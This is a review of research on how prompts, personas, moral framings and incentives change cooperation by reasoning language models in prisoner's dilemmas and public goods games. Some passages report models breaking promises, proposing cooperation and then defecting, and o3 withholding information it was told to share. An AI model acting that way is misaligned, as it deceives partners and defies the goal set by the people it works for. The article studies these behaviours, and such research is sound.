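# Prompting and training interventions that restore cooperation in reasoning language models

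## The games, and the loss of cooperation to be repaired

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Economists, psychologists and biologists have run such games in the laboratory for decades to see how often people cooperate (take the action that helps the group at a private cost) and how often they defect (take the action that is better for themselves). Researchers now test large language models on the same games, partly because these models have begun to negotiate, buy and share out resources for their users. In 2025 two research groups reported that models built to reason at length before answering cooperated much less than models that answer straight away. Attempts to restore cooperation leave the reasoning on and change the instructions, the persona the model adopts, the information it sees, or the model itself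 through further training.

### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time without communicating. The payoffs below are from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models. Each cell lists the player's own points first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
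| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns nothing by cooperating and 1 point by defecting. Defecting earns one point more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. A player who cares only about its own score doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. But the partner is scored the same way, and if both players follow this reasoning, they end up with 1 point each instead of the 2 they could have had.

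The public goods game extends this conflict to a group. In the version used in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), four players start with 100 points each, and each either puts all of them into a common pool or keeps them. The experimenters double the pool and divide it equally among all four players, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, each player finishes with 200 points. If nobody does, each keeps 100. But a player who contributes gets back only 50 points from their own 100, so contributing leaves that player 50 points worse off whatever the other three do. If only one player holds out, that player finishes with 250 points and the others with 150. If only one contributes, that player finishes with 50 and the others with 150.

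Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma uses the payoffs in the table above, multiplied by 100. Each player starts with 100 points and can keep them or give them to the partner, who receives double.

Both dominance arguments apply to a one-shot game, which the players play once. In a repeated game, players see earlier moves and can respond to a defection in later rounds, so even a selfish player can do better by cooperating.

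### What reasoning did to cooperation

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its decision. Any capable model will write one if prompted. A reasoning model writes a long one without being asked, because its developer has trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Li and Shirado tested both prompted chains of thought and reasoning models.

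The researchers first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 with no built-in reasoning, play the public goods game 100 times in each condition. When it answered directly, it contributed in 96% of trials. They then required a fixed number of written reasoning steps before the choice, and asked again whenever the model produced the wrong number. At five or six steps, the cooperation rate (the share of decisions in which a model cooperates) had already fallen by roughly 60%. Longer reasoning reduced it only a little further, to 33% at 15 steps. Cooperation fell by a similar amount, 57.7%, when the researchers showed the model its first answer and let it revise.

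Next they compared five model families with and without reasoning. The figures are cooperative choices out of 100 trials.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |
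| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 100 / 0 | 64 / 0 |

Cooperation is lower with reasoning in every row, but the size of the drop varies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The Qwen row is probably the strongest evidence, since it compares the same model with and without reasoning, and cooperation falls from complete to none. The OpenAI and DeepSeek rows each compare two separately released models, which may differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado also used only one wording per game, always listing the cooperative choice as Option A, and they note that this possible position bias still needs to be checked.

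To test whether the reasoning models were simply playing better, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. They ran every mix, from all GPT-4o to all o1, 100 times. Groups of GPT-4o alone earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 alone earned 740, with the total falling at each step as o1's share grew. These totals appear to count only gains over the points handed out each round, for which the maximum is 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more in the early rounds by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but GPT-4o contributed less and less when grouped with o1. Groups with two of each model started at 57.5% cooperation and settled below 50%.

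Human groups often limit free-riding by punishing it, so the lack of a way to punish might explain the models' loss of cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a game that allowed punishment. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined a group with or without sanctions, and decided how many tokens to contribute to that group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. When all seven agents are in one group, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the giver, compared with half a token in Li and Shirado's game, so the incentive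 to free-ride is stronger.

| Model | Mean contribution (of 20 tokens) | Decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69% |

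The top four rows are models without built-in reasoning and the bottom five are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their design on a laboratory experiment in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and about 93% of them had chosen the sanctioning group by the end. Llama matched that, but o1-mini joined the sanctioning group only 28% of the time. Its stated reason for one choice outside that group was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The option to punish or reward did not restore cooperation among agents that mostly stayed out of the group that offered it.

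In the o3-mini rows, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of what one would expect if more reasoning always made a model more selfish. The high-effort figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, as does the o1-preview figure, while the others average five. The table is good evidence that these reasoning models contributed less than these non-reasoning models, but weaker evidence that defection rises steadily with the amount of reasoning.

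### Newer models defect with or without reasoning

These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the contrast they found is less clear in newer models. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a Qwen3-30B model without built-in reasoning, and the older GPT-4o. Each model played four one-shot dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, without any of the mechanisms that CoopEval compares, such as binding contracts. The recent models almost always defected, most often in 100% of cases, whether or not they reasoned. The average payoff was 0.07, on a scale from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, though it free-rode in about 80% of its public goods decisions.

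This correction is important but has two limits. First, only Gemini 3 Flash in its non-reasoning setting answered without writing anything beforehand. The Qwen model counts as non-reasoning, but the prompt asked it to think step by step, so only one model supports the finding that recent models defect without any chain of thought. Second, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, whereas Li and Shirado set no goal. Such details can matter a great deal. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials in Li and Shirado's public goods game but in only about 20% in Tewolde and colleagues' version, although both games return half of each contributed point to the giver.

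It is no longer safe to assume that low cooperation is specific to reasoning models. Models like Gemini 3 Flash already defect without reasoning, so a repair that only undid the effect of reasoning would not make them cooperate.

The result also does not carry over to repeated play. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in ten cooperation games, typically of ten rounds, with the number of rounds announced in advance. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. (People in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas cooperate about 37% of the time.) Thinking made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5% and 26.5%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, at 36.6%, was slightly more cooperative than DeepSeek-V3,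 at 31.0%. The ranking should be read with some caution, because the strongest models played only against fixed strategies, once per pairing, while the cheaper ones also played each other. But such a wide range is hard to reconcile with a general disposition to defect.

Recent models will cooperate even in the prisoner's dilemma when given a reason. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), six of nine models always defected when their partner's reported similarity was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%.

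### When defection is the correct answer

One of the answers that Tewolde and colleagues print, from Gemini 3 Flash, works through the prisoner's dilemma with a little algebra. Let *p* be the probability that the player cooperates and *q* the probability that the partner does. The player's expected payoff is then

*p* · 2*q* + (1 − *p*) · (3*q* + (1 − *q*)) = 2*q* + 1 − *p*.

The player chooses *p* but has no control over *q*. Since *p* enters its payoff with a minus sign, the best choice is zero. The model defected, which was correct because its instructions were to maximise its own total points. A model that cooperated under those instructions would have miscalculated or disregarded its user.

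Under the same payoffs, a model asked instead to maximize the pair's combined score should cooperate every time. Cooperating takes one point from the player and gives the partner two, so it raises the total by one whatever the partner does. A model that fails to cooperate can therefore be correctly pursuing a goal that should have been set differently, and in such cases "repair" means changing the goal.

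The 2025 experiments are less clear-cut. Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the models an objective, so the models had to supply their own. Li and Shirado also described future interaction as "uncertain", which leaves even a selfish player some reason to cooperate. In a five-step reasoning chain they describe, GPT-4o's last step was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest, which it had not been told to do. It is easier to call this a loss of cooperation, because the same model nearly always contributed when it answered immediately.

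### What a successful repair must show

An intervention must at least increase cooperation compared with the same model playing the same game without it. The baseline matters because an instruction that raises GPT-4o's cooperation from 95% to 100% has not repaired any loss, and a gain in a small model that never reasoned is weak evidence about a reasoning model whose cooperation starts near zero.

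An intervention must also preserve the model's ability to reason. Forcing Qwen3-30B to answer immediately would have restored cooperation, but the model would have lost the benefits of reasoning. Mathematics or coding tests before and after an intervention can reveal such a loss. Among the games, the harmony game offers another check, because its payoffs make cooperation the better choice for the player as well as for the group. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found that the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated in this game, while older non-reasoning models did so less reliably. A model that defects in it is acting out of habit rather than responding to the payoffs. But cooperating in it doesn't show that a model is still reasoning, because a model that has learned to cooperate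 regardless of the payoffs will do the same.

Li and Shirado warn that free riders easily exploit unconditional generosity, gaining from a partner's cooperation while defecting themselves. In CoopEval's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated often. It averaged 0.72 points, less than the 1 point it could have secured by always defecting. The other five models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28, partly by exploiting it. In repeated games, the usual remedy is conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with partners who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who defect. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this in Affonso's games, cooperating 92.8% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% after a partner defected.

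A high cooperation rate can also hide a model that exploits its partners. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, when partners could no longer retaliate. Self-play experiments, in which a model plays only copies of itself, are poorly suited to detecting either problem because every partner has had the same treatment.

Finally, the effect has to transfer to games and partners the model was not prepared for. Even without any intervention, cooperation varies sharply between set-ups. In Li and Shirado's experiments, DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and 23 of 100 public goods games, but in those of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues it gave an average of 14 of its 20 tokens. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), longer visible histories also lowered cooperation in some models. Given this variation, a rise in cooperation in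 one game with one wording is weak evidence that a model has become more cooperative in general.

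## Instructions, personas and norms that give weight to other players

A reasoning model that defects in a one-shot dilemma has often correctly chosen the action that maximizes its own payoff. One way to restore cooperation is to tell the model that the other players' payoffs matter too. Researchers have done this with explicit goals, personas, preferences measured in people, and stories that turn an abstract choice into a moral one.

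Economists describe a player who cares about others with a single number. The player values an outcome at

own payoff + *w* × (sum of the other players' payoffs),

where *w* is the welfare weight. At *w* = 0 the player is selfish. At *w* = 1 it counts everyone's points equally, so it maximises the group's total.

### The weight at which cooperation becomes the better move

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose a player adds its partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight *w*, to its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*w* and defecting 3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 3*w* and defecting 1 + *w*. Cooperating is better in both cases when *w* is above 1/2, because it lowers the player's own payoff by one point and raises the partner's by two.

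In Li and Shirado's public goods game, contributing 100 points costs the giver 50 and brings each of the three others 50. A player who gives weight *w* to the others' payoffs prefers to contribute when 150*w* > 50, or *w* > 1/3. The threshold is higher in the seven-player game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. If all seven share one pool and nobody uses rewards or punishments, a contributed token costs the giver 0.77 and brings each of the six others 0.23, so *w* must exceed about 0.56.

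The same algebra that led Gemini 3 Flash to defect shows how an instruction could change its answer. With *p* and *q* as the two players' probabilities of cooperating, its own expected payoff was 2*q* + 1 − *p*. By symmetry, the partner's is 2*p* + 1 − *q*. Adding *w* times the partner's payoff gives

(2*q* + 1 − *p*) + *w*(2*p* + 1 − *q*) = *p*(2*w* − 1) + terms without *p*.

The best choice is never to cooperate when *w* = 0, because the factor in front of *p* is −1, and always to cooperate when *w* is above 1/2, because the factor is then positive. Raising *w* from 0 to above 1/2 can therefore reverse the model's conclusion even if it reasons just as carefully.

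There is some reason to expect reasoning models to follow a welfare instruction. At *w* = 1 the prisoner's dilemma becomes a harmony game, and de Melo and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested cooperated almost every time in such a game. But the payoffs in their prompt already favoured cooperation, whereas a model with a welfare instruction has to add up the payoffs itself and accept the sum as its goal.

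It also has to know how much the others count. A model that read "consider your partner" as a weight of 0.4 would contribute in Li and Shirado's public goods game and defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and would be consistent in doing so. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, quote an early prompt by the economist John Horton that avoids the ambiguity: "You only care about the total payoff of both players". That fixes *w* at 1. Newer versions of GPT-3 changed their choices in response to Horton's prompts, and older versions ignored them. (A prompt can also encourage cooperation at *w* = 0, by pointing to future rounds.)

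### Role descriptions

Most personas do not specify how much weight the model should give other players. Phelps and Russell wrote fifteen short role descriptions, three for each of five groups. The cooperative ones included "a helpful and cooperative individual who values teamwork", the altruistic ones "a selfless philanthropist", and the selfish ones "a cunning strategist". The control prompts were neutral or blank. Three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, none of them a reasoning model, then played six-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. The researchers randomly varied details such as option labels and letter case, and on average half of the set-ups included a request to explain each choice.

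The control personas cooperated in 56% of rounds. Cooperative and altruistic descriptions raised this to 62% and 67%, while selfish and competitive ones had a larger effect, lowering it to 41% and 34%. The game prompt may partly explain this difference, since it gave every persona the object "to earn as much money as possible" along with an instruction to stay in role. The personas had more effect in a one-shot dictator game, where one player divides money and the other has no say. On a scale from 0 to 1, generosity rose from 0.18 in the control group to 0.38 with cooperative personas and 0.44 with altruistic ones.

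Later prompts imply quite different things. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single adjective, as in "You are a generous decision maker". *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) defines a selfless person as one "willing to give everything to others". This is closer to self-sacrifice than to concern for the group, because it would mean valuing others' money more than one's own.

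A persona can also alter cooperation without mentioning anyone's welfare. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) gave personas to four small open models (roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters) that played repeatedly against GPT-4.1 mini. In the standard form of Split or Steal, two players share a pot if both choose to split, a lone stealer takes everything, and two stealers get nothing. Prosocial and principled personas cooperated most consistently, and analytical personas were more likely to exploit the partner. To split, a player has to value fairness or expect the partner to retaliate in later rounds. Concern for the total isn't enough, because stealing from a partner who splits leaves the total unchanged.

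### Social Value Orientation

Psychologists have a way to measure roughly what *w* stands for. In the usual test of Social Value Orientation, a person chooses six times among nine ways of dividing points between themselves and someone else. The result is an angle:

angle = arctan((mean points to the other − 50) / (mean points to oneself − 50)).

An angle of 0° means that the person cares only about their own points, and 45° means that they weigh both players' points equally. The tangent of the angle is therefore a rough estimate of *w*. The test classes people between 22.45° and 57.15° as cooperative. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma above requires an angle of at least 26.6°, so a person near the lower boundary, where the weight is about 0.41, can be classed as cooperative and still prefer to defect.

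Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, put 56 such profiles from human participants into prompts. They listed the six choices as if the model had made them, added the angle and its label, and told the model to "act accordingly". The models then played the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. Whoever stops takes three quarters of it, and the other player gets the rest. If nobody has stopped after six decisions, the players share the pot equally in one version and get nothing in the other. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the end stops on the first turn.

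The payoffs determine how much weight a player must give the other player for passing to be the better move. The second column below gives this weight for the version with an equal final split, assuming the partner would stop at the next turn. The last two columns come from the regression curves that Saponara and colleagues fitted to all eight models together. The two angles, 8° and 37°, were among the most common in the human sample and correspond to weights of about 0.14 and 0.75.

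| Decision | Weight needed to pass | Chance of stopping at 8° | Chance of stopping at 37° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 54% | 33% |

A player who calculated strictly would stop at every decision at 8° and at none at 37°. The models moved in that direction each time, but much less sharply. In the last column, the chances of stopping rank in exactly the same order as the weights, including the dip at the sixth decision. One would expect this if the models were trading off the two payoffs, but an average over eight quite different models is weak evidence about any one of them.

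The version that ends with nothing is a better test of whether the models simply took "prosocial" to mean "pass", because passing at the last decision destroys the whole pot and helps nobody. The models stopped at that decision more than 80% of the time, and slightly more often with prosocial profiles.

All eight models, which included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, ran with reasoning switched off, so the experiment shows little about how models would use the same profile when reasoning at length. Understanding was also uneven. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to the human results in the equal-split version, yet its chance of passing the whole comprehension test was below 23%. Saponara and colleagues aimed to imitate people rather than maximise cooperation. In the version that ends with nothing, six of the eight models matched the human results less closely than a coin toss did, even with the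 profiles.

The model's own tendencies may also limit the effect of the profile in the prompt. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), which assigned angles to players in the card game Port of Mars, gives as one possible explanation of its results that the prompts could not fully override the models' prosocial tendencies. Such tendencies are hard to measure. When Saponara and colleagues gave the models the original test without a profile, the results changed with the order of the options and with whether the model chose for itself or predicted a participant's choice.

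### Moral framings

Moral framing changes what the choice is about, whereas the experiments so far tell the model who it is. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) sets the prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game in three stories. In one, business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings truthfully. In another, rival AI companies can respect or violate their users' privacy. In the third, competing manufacturers choose between a safe cleaning product and a cheaper, harmful one. The prompts set no explicit goal. Each model played repeated games against a partner that always cooperated and one that always defected, with and without a rule that ended the game if the model's earnings fell too low.

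The table gives the average cooperation rate, counting partial contributions proportionally. The payoff columns range from 0 (the worst possible result against the given partner) to 100 (the best).

| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral | Payoff, neutral | Payoff, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 67.7 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 79.8 | 32.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 34.0% | 55.8% | 66.3 | 43.1 |
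| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 79.4 | 49.3 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 20.1% | 46.9% | 80.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 17.8% | 30.1% | 81.6 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 93.6 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.7% | 15.3% | 99.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.0% | 7.9% | 100 | 91.5 |

Every model cooperated more when given a moral story, including the three reasoning models. But DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which cooperated least to begin with, still defected in the large majority of rounds. Reasoning doesn't fully explain the differences in gains, since DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, gained little more than R1. Still, o3-mini and GPT-4o both started at a 20.1% cooperation rate, and GPT-4o gained nearly twice as much.

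The stories also differ in ways unrelated to how serious the wrong is. Most models cooperated most under the contract and least in the privacy case. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship matters, because the contract binds partners while the other stories involve competitors. The payoffs may be another reason. If one company violates privacy and the other doesn't, the violator gets 75% of the users instead of 50%, and the rival loses what the violator gains. A model that valued its rival's profit as highly as its own would be indifferent. The harm falls on the users, who aren't players, so a welfare weight on the other player doesn't protect them.

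The effects were at least not due to the particular wording of the prompts. Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of the set-ups three times each for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and cooperation changed by 1.8 percentage points on average.

### When helping costs nothing

A welfare instruction should work best where helping doesn't lower the helper's own payoff, since any positive weight on others' payoffs then favours helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) sets up such a case, with ten copies of one model working in a simulated company for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each task needs four pieces, and completing one earns that agent $10,000. Agents can request pieces from one another, and a public directory lists who holds what. Sending a piece costs nothing and earns nothing, and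 the sender keeps a copy. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate with the others and that its goal is "maximizing the system's overall revenue", which sets *w* to 1 in the formula.

Yadav and colleagues compared eight models with a simple script that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits tasks at once. The script's average of 204 completed tasks served as the ceiling. Five of the models (o3, o3-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are reasoning models, all from 2025.

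To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the system asks for every missing piece and the agents only have to answer and submit, so a shortfall should reflect unwillingness to share. With automatic answers, the system grants every request, so a shortfall should reflect poor requesting or submitting. They then tried three interventions in separate runs:

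- **An explicit protocol** told agents to request all they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as possible.
- **Hidden peer information** removed the board showing other agents' revenue, along with public system messages and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts.
- **A payment for sharing** gave the sender $1,000 for each piece it truthfully sent.

All figures are percentages of the script's 204 tasks.

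| Model | Baseline | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | Protocol | Hidden peers | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 55 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 65 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 58 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 57 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 32 | 33 |
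| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 21 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 7 |

In the baseline column, o3 completed only a third as many tasks as o3-mini, a weaker model. But across the eight models, chatbot ratings had practically no correlation with performance (*r* = 0.16), and Gemini 2.5 Pro, another strong reasoning model, did best. The title therefore goes too far in suggesting that capability reduces cooperation.

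Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini actively withheld information, since all three did well when answers were automated and badly when requests were automated. The evidence is convincing for o3. The researchers searched the short private notes that agents wrote each round, and 39.3% of o3's contained language about withholding, bargaining or putting its own tasks first. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

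The case is weak for o3-mini, since only 0.1% of its notes contained such language and it answered 94.6% of requests in the baseline. When the requests became automatic, the share of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted fell from 95% to 61%, a drop unrelated to sharing. The volume of automatic requests may have distracted it from its own work.

The interventions also don't cleanly separate unwilling models from incompetent ones. The payment nearly tripled o3's output, while the protocol less than doubled it, which fits a model that was capable but reluctant. But GPT-5-mini, supposedly reluctant too, gained more from the protocol than from the payment. The protocol's wording may explain this, because "send information to agents who requested it" turns a goal into an order and so addresses reluctance as directly as confusion.

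Hiding peer information had mixed effects. It helped o3-mini more than either of the other interventions did and doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low output, which might mean that comparing revenues had made these models competitive. But the intervention also erased the agents' earlier notes, so the cause is unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, though with five runs per condition its results overlap with the baseline.

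Every run included the instruction to maximise total revenue, so the experiment can't show how much that instruction helped. It does show that the instruction can fail badly even when a model has no selfish reason to disobey it. The payment for sharing works by making it profitable for a model to help others, so it would work just as well on a model with *w* = 0.

### Words without the matching moves

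The thresholds apply only if the model adopts the weight, and cooperative language is poor evidence that it has. *From Apology to Action* (2026) prints exchanges between current models in a repeated dilemma. In one, Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation. Gemini and GPT-5.5 kept their word in other exchanges. These are all selected examples, so they don't show how common either outcome is. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that a Qwen model made 143 explicit promises to contribute to a common pool and broke 13.3% of them.

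Cooperative moves can also be misleading. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a game where six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses a target of 120, all players lose their remaining money with a known probability. When that probability is zero, paying in benefits nobody, so no amount of weight on other players' welfare can justify it, but four of the five models still paid in.

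Huynh and colleagues then replaced loaded phrases in the prompt, such as "climate account", with neutral ones, which made no difference. Adding that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff" reduced the pointless contributions in most models. Stating the goal explicitly thus changed behaviour more than neutral wording did, although here it made the models more selfish. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy paid more at each level of risk, but they still contributed about the same amount. The five production models, from 2025 and 2026, included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but at least two (Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20) ran without reasoning.

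### Generosity towards defectors

An instruction can also make a player put too much weight on its partner's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player with *w* above 1/2 prefers to cooperate even with a partner who always defects, so it earns nothing while the partner earns 3 points a round.

The weight *w* that a player must give its partner's payoff to prefer cooperation depends on the game's payoffs. Phelps and Russell paid each player $5 for mutual cooperation and $3 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received $7 and the cooperator nothing. With these payoffs, cooperation is better against a cooperator when *w* exceeds 0.4, and against a defector when it exceeds 0.75. A player with a weight between these values would match its partner's move even in a single round, so moderate concern for others can produce conditional cooperation.

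The personas behaved somewhat like this. Cooperative ones cooperated more with a partner who played tit-for-tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move) than with one who also copied but opened with a defection. They cooperated no less with a partner who always defected than with the copier who opened with a defection. In the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, altruistic personas cooperated at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner, so "cooperative" is the safer word for a persona that will play with strangers.

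Moral stories seem to have weakened this protection in some models. Backmann and colleagues measured how closely each model's moves matched its partner's previous move. Half of the partners always cooperated and half always defected, so this measure and the average cooperation rate together give a rough rate for each kind of partner. For o3-mini, cooperation with cooperators rose from about 38% to 53%, while cooperation with defectors rose from about 2% to 41%. Most of the apparent moral improvement was therefore cooperation with partners who exploited it. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, and its cooperation with defectors rose from about 6% to 60%. DeepSeek-R1 remained more selective, cooperating about 26% of the time with cooperators and 5% with defectors.

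Whether this is a failure depends on who retaliation would harm. Answering a rival's privacy violation with another one harms more users. The contract story involves only the two partners, so continued honesty towards a partner who cheats is much harder to defend.

### Egoists and altruists across prompts

The models Affonso tested differed widely under identical prompts, so a model's own disposition may matter more than the wording. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, looked for stable types of disposition. In their simulation, 225 copies of a model live in nine city blocks and can move between them. Residents are happiest in a half-full block and prefer one slightly above half full to one slightly below, so a move that benefits one resident can lower total happiness. The prompt explained both the personal and the collective reward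 and left the model to weigh them.

The prompt had three versions, ranging from one that didn't mention other decision-makers to one that advised thinking about how others would respond. Without communication between residents, o3-mini made no altruistic moves under any version. Altruistic moves made up 48%, 52% and 50% of DeepSeek-R1's moves, and 52%, 54% and 41% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The R1 and Gemini populations always reached the best possible total, while o3-mini's stayed at about 86% of it. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning alone did not determine whether a model acted altruistically.

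A shared norm made some of the egoists more altruistic. When residents could post and endorse messages, a popular post among the o1-mini agents urged everyone to keep densities balanced by staying put. Under the middle version of the prompt, altruistic moves rose from 0.3% to 2.7% in o1-mini and from 0% to 22.7% in the small, non-reasoning Qwen2.5-7B, but stayed at 0% in o3-mini.

However, the three versions varied how much strategic thinking the prompt encouraged and never told the model how much to value the other players. The types stayed the same when the hints changed, but they might not under an instruction like Horton's.

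The types may also differ less than their labels suggest. Li and colleagues print the reasoning behind individual moves, with the payoffs. An o1-mini agent gained 0.02 for itself while everyone else lost 1.46, which implies a welfare weight below 0.0137. A DeepSeek-R1 agent gave up 0.02 so that the others gained 1.42, which implies a weight above 0.0141. A weight of about 0.014 therefore separates the egoist from the altruist, far below the 1/3 or 1/2 that cooperation requires in the standard dilemmas. R1 appears as an altruist here but cooperated in 0.7% of Backmann and colleagues' neutral games and in none of Li and Shirado's, and any weight between 0.014 and 1/3 would fit all three results. But R1 may simply have been responding to the mention of the collective reward as something to consider, which was in this simulation but not in the other two experiments.

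## Instructions to reason about the long run and about everyone doing the same

A selfish player can have good reason to cooperate if the game continues. A prompt can point this out without asking the model to care about anyone else, so the welfare weight stays at zero and only the calculation changes. Researchers have also prompted models with a question from moral philosophy, "what if everybody does that?" This may work mainly by getting the model to calculate the result of everyone making the same choice, rather than by appealing to conscience.

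### The chance of another round

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, earning 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for defecting against a cooperator. After each round, they play another with probability δ. One player uses grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects, then defecting forever.

A player who always cooperates expects a total of

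2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 points, then 1 point in every later round, for a total of

3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains one point in the current round and loses one point in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), so the expected loss equals the gain when δ is 1/2.

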